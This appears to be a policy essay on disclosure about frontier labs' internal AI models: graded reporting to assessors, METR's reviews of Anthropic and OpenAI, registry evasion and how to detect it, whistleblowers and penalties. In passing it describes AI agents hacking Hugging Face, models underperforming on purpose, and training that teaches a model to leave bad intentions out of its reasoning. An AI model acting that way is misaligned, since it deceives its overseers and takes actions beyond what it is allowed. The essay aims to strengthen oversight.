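A company can share a fact with selected people without publishing it. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR has suggested that companies could share sensitive information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. A graded scheme for internal models could work as follows.

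| Information | Public | Government | Independent assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score of the best internal model, with its date and margin of error | Every quarter | Every quarter | Every quarter |
| Number of unreleased models in use, with start dates | Count and month | Exact dates | Exact dates and access logs |
| Score on each benchmark | On release, or after six months | Every quarter | Every quarter, with full test records |
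| Dangerous capabilities | Whether the model crossed the company's threshold | Full results | Full results and access to the model |
| Training methods and computing | None | Total computing | Whatever the assessor needs to explain the results |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | After the company has fixed them | As soon as it finds them | As soon as it finds them |
| Redactions | List of subjects | Full text | Full text |

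Something similar already happens before some releases. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received the scores of Anthropic's models on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a member of staff. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and could read the model's reasoning during that time. METR drafted a summary for the public, which Anthropic could edit before METR signed off on the final text. Anthropic shouldn't have had that right, because readers can't tell whose judgement they are reading if a company can edit the assessor's summary.

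Giving an assessor full access also gives attackers another place to steal secrets from. METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026 (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

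METR limits the damage from any leak by restricting who knows what. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know its capabilities or which company built it, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions are sensible, but an assessor with deep access to several leading companies would be an attractive target for government hackers. This is a reason to send the assessor results and documents where possible, and to leave the model on the developer's computers.

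### The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good test of graded disclosure because Anthropic wrote public and private versions, and METR read both. In the public version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

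METR found from figures in the private version that the acceleration was 1.97 by one leading indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The two versions are consistent, since a company whose best estimate is slightly below two can honestly write that it hasn't reached two. But the public version left out how close the estimate was to two and how confident Anthropic was in it. Readers most needed these details because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at a factor of two.

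Anthropic gives the same reasons for these redactions as for those in other documents. In another risk report, it says it removes text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It also asks the internal and external reviewers who see the full text to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

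By that test, the data behind the estimate may well deserve protection, because they could show rivals which methods were working. It's harder to justify leaving out the statement that the true figure might exceed two, since that statement describes no method and wouldn't help an attacker. It might encourage rivals to automate their own research, but Anthropic had already told them that AI was making its research significantly faster.

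Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also reviewed the same report for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and agreed that the risk was low. But examples Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In both cases, the private version was less reassuring. Two cases from one company don't establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that redactions leave the overall impression unchanged.

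METR did what a graded scheme requires of an assessor, but slowly. It published its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, 83 days after the report and 113 days after the report's cutoff date. If time horizons double every 3.5 months, they would have roughly doubled between the cutoff and the review's publication, when readers learned that Anthropic might already have passed its threshold.

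An outside review can also find that a company's conclusion is more credible than the evidence the company gives for it. METR reviewed Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests.

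One rule would have improved the wording in August. A company may remove evidence from the public version, but it must state its conclusion there with the same range and confidence as in the private version. The assessor reads both versions, so it could check before publication that the conclusions match.

### Embedded assessors and disclosed redactions

In October 2026, METR proposed a way for developers to work with it regularly on this kind of evidence. METR would assess alignment, including whether a company's training might be hiding signs of worse behaviour, and control, meaning whether internal AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. It would also study how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

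Under these terms, the company can redact anything that isn't public, but METR can tell readers that the company made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The next day, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results.

This was an improvement on the terms for Jurkovic and colleagues, who had begun their review earlier. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or vetoed it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. But if Anthropic had blocked the review, readers would not have known about it, so a published review under those terms is weaker evidence than it looks.

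The redaction statement is most useful when it is specific. For METR's report on GPT-5, Sato, who worked on it, listed what METR had removed: some details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background about an interim report. None of it affected the conclusions. Readers can use a list like that to judge what they are missing, whereas "we have removed some confidential information" could cover anything.

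However, even with a specific list of redactions, readers can't tell whether the missing evidence supports a higher or lower estimate. After METR's November assessment of Anthropic, readers knew roughly what Anthropic had removed, but not whether each item made the acceleration look larger or smaller. For every important redaction, METR could state whether the removed evidence raised its estimate, lowered it or made it less certain. That would reveal very little about how Anthropic trains its models.

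Cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, so assessing four companies every quarter at the same depth would take about ten people. In late 2025, METR said it could use around $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026. Donors or governments would have to pay, since an assessor that depends on the companies' money would have a reason to be lenient.

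### Cotra's case for public evidence

Even a trustworthy assessor needs an agreed standard for judging results. When the FDA reviews a trial, the company and the agency have usually agreed beforehand on what the drug should do and how to measure it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that research on losing control of AI has nothing comparable. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove.

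Cotra's personal view is that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and that outside investigators should instead act like scientists, testing ideas about the risk and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could make the difficult judgements themselves.

Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies could learn enough about each other's safety work to repeat it, which is socially and legally difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have much less to gain from rapid progress than the companies' employees do, could help set standards. The public could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, because both would have to show their evidence.

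The first benefit of disclosure is that competitors learn from it, which is also what companies say they fear. For some subjects, there is no real conflict. Anthropic loses little if OpenAI copies its method for catching a misbehaving agent, and everyone is safer. But evidence on how AI speeds up research is also evidence on how to speed up research, and Cotra's argument doesn't resolve that conflict. Cotra accepts that investigators will have to work around redactions. METR's report on the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

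Graded disclosure and public evidence therefore suit different problems. An assessor's verdict may be enough to establish that a company's model scored 160 on a known test. A confidential verdict settles much less when experts disagree about the method as well as the facts, as they do on questions such as whether AI caused most of an acceleration. More of the evidence on such questions needs to be public, even though this is the evidence companies most want to keep private.

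### What would correct the trends most cheaply

Correcting a capability trend requires much less information than assessing a company's safety. The most useful single item is the overall score of the company's best internal model, with a margin of error and the date when staff could first use the model. People tracking the trend could plot that score directly, and it would not reveal the training method or how much computing the company had used.

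Anthropic has already published most of this for one model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the August risk report covered Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic didn't intend to release. Anthropic scored Model 2 about 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on its own capability index, with wide error bars, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That is a lead of about 1.3 months at the ECI's usual 14 points a year, or less than three weeks at the faster recent pace of Anthropic's index.

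A single overall score can mislead, though. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored only 50.3%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 a wide range of general skills because it was meant for internal work. If other companies also build specialised research models, an overall index will understate their lead in AI research, the field that matters most for forecasts. Companies should therefore also report a score for AI research tasks.

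The next most useful items to report are the number of unreleased models in use and the month when staff got access to each one. These would let outsiders estimate release lags without the right truncation described earlier. These dates are a little more sensitive than scores because they could reveal how often a company finishes a large training run, but rounding them to the month would hide most of that.

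A company that won't publish even a score could give the score to an assessor, which would publish only the highest one in the industry. The frontier trend depends on the best model at each date, so readers could follow it without knowing which company built that model. A company that saw a score above its own would know that someone was ahead, but not who. The assessor would have to run the same tests on every company's model, because scores on the companies' own indexes aren't comparable.

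## How developers could evade a registry, and how that could be detected

A company could technically comply with most registration rules and still keep outsiders from learning much about its best model. Drug companies have used some of the methods for doing this, and several are easier to use with AI.

| Route | Nearest medical counterpart | Trace | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not running a test | Not starting a trial that might go badly | A blank in the register, if the test is compulsory | Anyone |
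| Testing weakly | A trial too small or too short to detect a side effect | Low scores for a model that staff trust with hard work | Outside testers, auditors, staff |
| Registering many vague evaluations | Vague primary outcomes | Many entries and few results | Anyone |
| Keeping a model just under the trigger | Designing a study as phase 1, which US law exempts | Computing or staff numbers just below the limit | Auditors, staff |
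| Calling a new model a checkpoint of an old one | Clearing a changed device as equivalent to an older one | A jump in computing or scores under one model number | Auditors, staff |
| Moving work to an uncovered affiliate or country | Running a trial abroad | Contracts, payments, and staff who change employer | Suppliers, tax authorities, investors |

### Skipped, weak and vague tests

A company that suspects its new AI model is good at hacking can decide not to test that ability, and then it has no result to report. Drug companies can also avoid a trial they expect to lose, such as a comparison with a rival's drug. But they can't avoid trials altogether, because the FDA won't approve a new drug without evidence that it works. An AI developer, by contrast, doesn't need anyone's approval to let its own staff use a model.

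A developer's disclosures can mislead even if it doesn't plan to deceive anyone, because a developer that hardly looks for incidents can truthfully say that it found none. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR checked Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR agreed with the conclusion but advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that its statements about not finding any would be more convincing.

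Even when tests aren't compulsory, an auditor could look for ones that the company ran on its previous model but dropped for the new one. The company may have a good reason, such as the old test having become too easy, but it should have to give that reason.

A weak test is harder to spot than a missing one because it still produces a result. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought the model might reliably do hour-long software tasks with very expensive software around it, for example by sampling 1,000 answers and taking the most common one, but considered this too expensive to make Opus 4 dangerous. If a model picks the right one of two answers 60% of the time, and its errors are independent, the majority of 101 samples will be right about 98% of the time. There is no sign that Anthropic was hiding anything,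 but a company that wanted a low score could allow one sample in the test and use hundreds in its own research.

It could also weaken the model, by training the version for testing to do worse in one area. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that no such training had taken place. The list also covered tools or settings that could unlock abilities METR didn't know about, and whether METR's access was good enough to match the best performance anyone had seen inside the company. (A model that does badly on purpose is a different problem, since it would fool the company too.)

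The best evidence of a weak test is probably how staff use the model. If a company reports that its model fails at day-long research tasks, but its researchers give it such tasks every day, an auditor who compares the test results with the usage logs will notice. Forecasts are another check. METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance in advance, mainly to reveal surprises. If a developer registered its expected scores before training ended, a result far below them would be a reason to examine the test. A dishonest company could lower its forecast too, but it would have to plan this months ahead and involve more people.

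A developer could flood a registry with vague evaluations, since a language model can write hundreds of plausible test plans in an afternoon. It could register 200, report 30 and close the rest as "superseded". Outsiders could see that the plans were vague and that 170 results were missing, but not which of those results mattered. The registry's staff would have to reject plans that lack a measure and a threshold, and hold the developer to the few main tests it had named in advance.

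### Models just outside the rules

If a registry covers models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, a company can avoid registering by stopping a training run at 9.5 × 10^25. If it covers models with at least 50 users, the company can limit access to 49 employees. Better training methods make a computing limit easier to stay under. Researchers use "effective compute" to mean the amount of computing a model would have needed with some fixed set of older methods. If a company's methods become twice as efficient, a run of 9.5 × 10^25 operations will have an effective compute of 1.9 × 10^26, and the company still won't have to register the model.

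There are too few frontier models to detect developers deliberately stopping runs just below the threshold with the kind of statistical test that researchers use on drug trials. Suppose developers do 20 large runs a year, and an honest run has a 5% chance of ending just below the threshold. Three or more would end there by chance in about 8% of years, so three such runs in a year would be weak evidence of evasion. An auditor would do better to read the plan for each run and ask why it stopped where it did.

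Relabelling is probably the more serious problem, because it fits the way developers already work. US device makers can often avoid new clinical trials by showing that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Anthropic openly made a similar argument when it extended its sabotage report from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 and to future models within a stated scope. METR agreed that the report could cover Opus 4.1, but relied partly on redacted details about how the two models differed, so readers of the public report couldn't have checked that judgment.

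A fingerprint of the model's files would show that they had changed, but not how much the model had improved. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that developers state whether an internal model is a fine-tuned or distilled variant of a public one. That would help, but a company could describe almost any new model as a variant of something. A numerical rule is safer, such as requiring a new entry once further training has used 10% as much computing as the original training, or once the model's ECI score has risen by five points. Both changes should be measured from the last registered version, so that a company can't avoid the rule with many small updates.

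Moving the work to another company or country takes more effort. California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so setting up a subsidiary with no sales wouldn't get around the state's revenue threshold. A developer could instead pay an independent start-up to train a model and then license the model from it, or do the training in a country without such rules. US clinical trial law is similarly limited to trials with some connection to the United States.

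This route leaves the most evidence outside the company, because somebody has to supply the chips and electricity, employ the staff and receive the money. But each of them sees only part of the arrangement and may have no reason to report it. A simpler law would require any company that sells AI in a state to register every frontier model its staff use, wherever the model came from. Similarly, the FDA can insist on seeing foreign trials because the company wants to sell the drug in the United States.

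### What METR could verify in 2025

METR had unusually good access for its 2025 review. From August to October, it read Anthropic's full report and a draft of an internal review, and sent the company questions. Even so, METR had to assume many answers were given in good faith. It said its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave its bad intentions out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Follow-up questions can therefore catch a cooperative company's honest mistakes, but they would work less well on a company that had prepared consistent false answers.

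METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account was consistent with the company's. If one in ten relevant employees knew that an answer was false and would say so, one interview would have a 10% chance of revealing it, ten would have a 65% chance, and twenty would have an 88% chance. These figures assume that the assessor picks employees at random rather than relying on volunteers.

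### Records, repeat tests and auditors

METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had grown between models. An auditor with access to the raw computing logs could do better, at least for large training runs.

Suppose each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours. A company with 300,000 of these chips has 216 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its invented accounts might look like this:

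| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 90 |
| Training registered models | 60 |
| Staff use of registered models | 40 |
| Repairs and idle time | 15 |
| Unexplained | 11 |

The unexplained hours are only 5% of the total, but they would be enough for an unregistered run of 10^26 operations in a little over six months. The accounts would have to be accurate to within a few per cent to rule this out. Chip purchases and electricity bills provide an outside check on the total, but not on how the company divided it. The computing used for distillation and short fine-tuning runs could easily be smaller than the error in the accounts, so computing records are much more useful for detecting a hidden large model than a hidden improvement to a registered one.

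Outsiders can also repeat tests. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, and that outside teams use their own methods in open-ended testing. Results for an early checkpoint may no longer hold for the final model, so some tests need repeating on the final model. Once a model is public, anyone can repeat the tests, so a company that reported a falsely low internal score before release would risk exposure.

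A model that stays internal carries no such risk. The law could require companies to keep the exact files of every registered version for a few years, so that an assessor could run the test again. Storage would cost very little compared with training, but the company would have to protect old models from theft for longer.

Auditors need enough independence to publish what they find. In a review of how OpenAI had tested its open-weight gpt-oss models, METR (2025) originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because it considers the content of drafts confidential. METR did so, and its conclusions stayed the same. But people catch outcome switching in medicine by comparing early versions with final ones, so a company that keeps its drafts confidential can prevent one of the most useful checks. If a neutral registry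 held the testing plans, auditors could compare them with the published results without needing the company's drafts.

### Staff who know what happened

Many of these evasions would leave evidence that only employees could easily interpret. Employees know whether a test was half-hearted and whether a "checkpoint" was really a new model. One way to use this knowledge is to have named managers sign a statement that the register is complete and that the tests used the company's best methods. METR's checklist came close to this, and METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the company's answers so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

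Attestations also matter legally, because a company that might otherwise have hidden a model without lying would have to sign a false statement. The manager who signs has a personal reason to ask awkward questions first. An attestation won't help if it is vague, or if the manager can plausibly claim ignorance.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for better protection for staff. They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". California's SB 53 now protects employees who assess critical safety risks when they report certain dangers or violations to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate. The law doesn't list outside evaluators, such as METR, as recipients of protected reports.

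In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that shows why this might matter. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

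The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' hack of Hugging Face. According to Korbak, OpenAI gave no more details, and talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems and, according to the researchers' letter, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that the three feared OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI also denied this.

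Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something against company policy. OpenAI answered the researchers' letter with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). But the statement quoted by ABC News didn't specify what the three had disclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether the punishment was fair.

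The firings may make other staff less open with assessors, whichever side was right. An employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs after contact with outsiders, and doesn't know which disclosure the company objected to, has good reason to say less to the next assessor. The three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had already discouraged people from speaking freely.

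A clear rule made in advance would help. It would let staff tell an approved assessor anything relevant to the assessor's work, require the assessor to keep it confidential, and stop the company from treating the conversation as a breach. The company could still punish leaks to competitors or the press. The assessor should also receive complaints directly. In 2025, METR had to ask Anthropic whether anyone had reported violations, and Anthropic said it had received no reports of violations of its safety policy related to sabotage. Anonymity alone is weak protection, because only a handful of people may know about an internal model.

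### Choosing a penalty

| Sanction | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Simple to apply to a missed deadline | Often tiny compared with the company's revenue |
| Loss of market access | Threatens the income from new products | Hurts customers too, so governments may hesitate |
| Procurement conditions | A government can impose them as a buyer | Reach only companies that want its contracts |
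| Liability | Injured people can sue without waiting for a regulator | Usually requires harm that someone can trace to the company |
| Securities law | Investors have money at stake | Covers misleading statements better than silence |
| Public league tables | Cheap and quick | Rank only what people know about |

A company profits from evading the registry if its gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 50%, California's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation deters only companies that would gain less than $500,000. The EU's maximum for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would be $300 million, enough to deter evasion worth up to $150 million. Better detection strengthens deterrence just as a higher fine does, and may be politically easier.

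Blocking a company's new products is a much stronger sanction, and the one that most resembles the FDA's power over drugs. Semafor reports that Representative Ro Khanna has called for certification of new models, along with liability and criminal penalties for companies. Certification would also have to cover internal models, as in the sanction Kwon and Casper list. But a ban is too harsh a penalty for filing a form late, and a regulator with no milder option might do nothing. Procurement rules might also go unenforced, because a government that badly wants the best model is likely to make an exception.

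Liability is poorly suited to hidden evaluations because a missing test result may harm nobody for years. The Hugging Face hack, by contrast, gave plaintiffs a break-in to point to. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that a campaign group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI after the hack under California's computer-access law. The group sought an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, rather than money. OpenAI called the suit meritless. Legislators could make liability more useful for hidden evaluations by letting courts assume that a developer was careless if it skipped a compulsory test and its model later caused the damage the test was meant to predict.

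Securities law has a similar gap. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the main rule against misleading investors covers half-truths but not pure silence. A company could therefore be liable for falsely saying that its best model is on sale, but probably not for saying nothing about its internal models. Public attestations would partly close this gap by giving investors a specific statement to challenge.

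A regulator could sensibly combine automatic daily fines for late results, rising with the company's revenue, with a block on new products for deliberate concealment. The FDA's record suggests that imposing a modest penalty every time matters more than having a severe one in reserve. League tables would add little pressure by themselves, but they would show whether the regulator was imposing the fines.

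### A handful of companies

In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, but an AI regulator would mainly have to watch a handful of large developers. It could assign a permanent team to each, as US bank supervisors do for the largest banks, and check every registered model instead of a sample. Competitors would also help detect evasion, since they hire each other's staff and study each other's products closely.

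But an AI assessor depends much more on each company than an auditor of drug sponsors does. METR wrote that its 2026 assessment of four developers "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and that its work depends on good relationships with companies. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Each of these decisions may have been reasonable. But if one of the four companies had refused to work with METR again, METR would have lost a quarter of its subjects, whereas losing one sponsor would make little difference to an auditor of 2,200.

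Governments have the same difficulty, because they rely on these companies for economic growth and increasingly for defence. Liu describes a September 2026 hearing at which senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would hand China the lead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems doing (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

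Political pressure can also encourage disclosure. Three weeks before the hearing, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent Altman a letter that cited reports of OpenAI restricting independent auditing of its agents' failures. Few drug sponsors with an overdue trial receive this kind of attention from a senator. But senators tend to intervene after a dramatic incident, and a missing quarterly report is unlikely to prompt a letter. If participation were compulsory, routine checks would depend less on what is in the news, and an assessor could publish an unfavourable finding without worrying that the company would leave.
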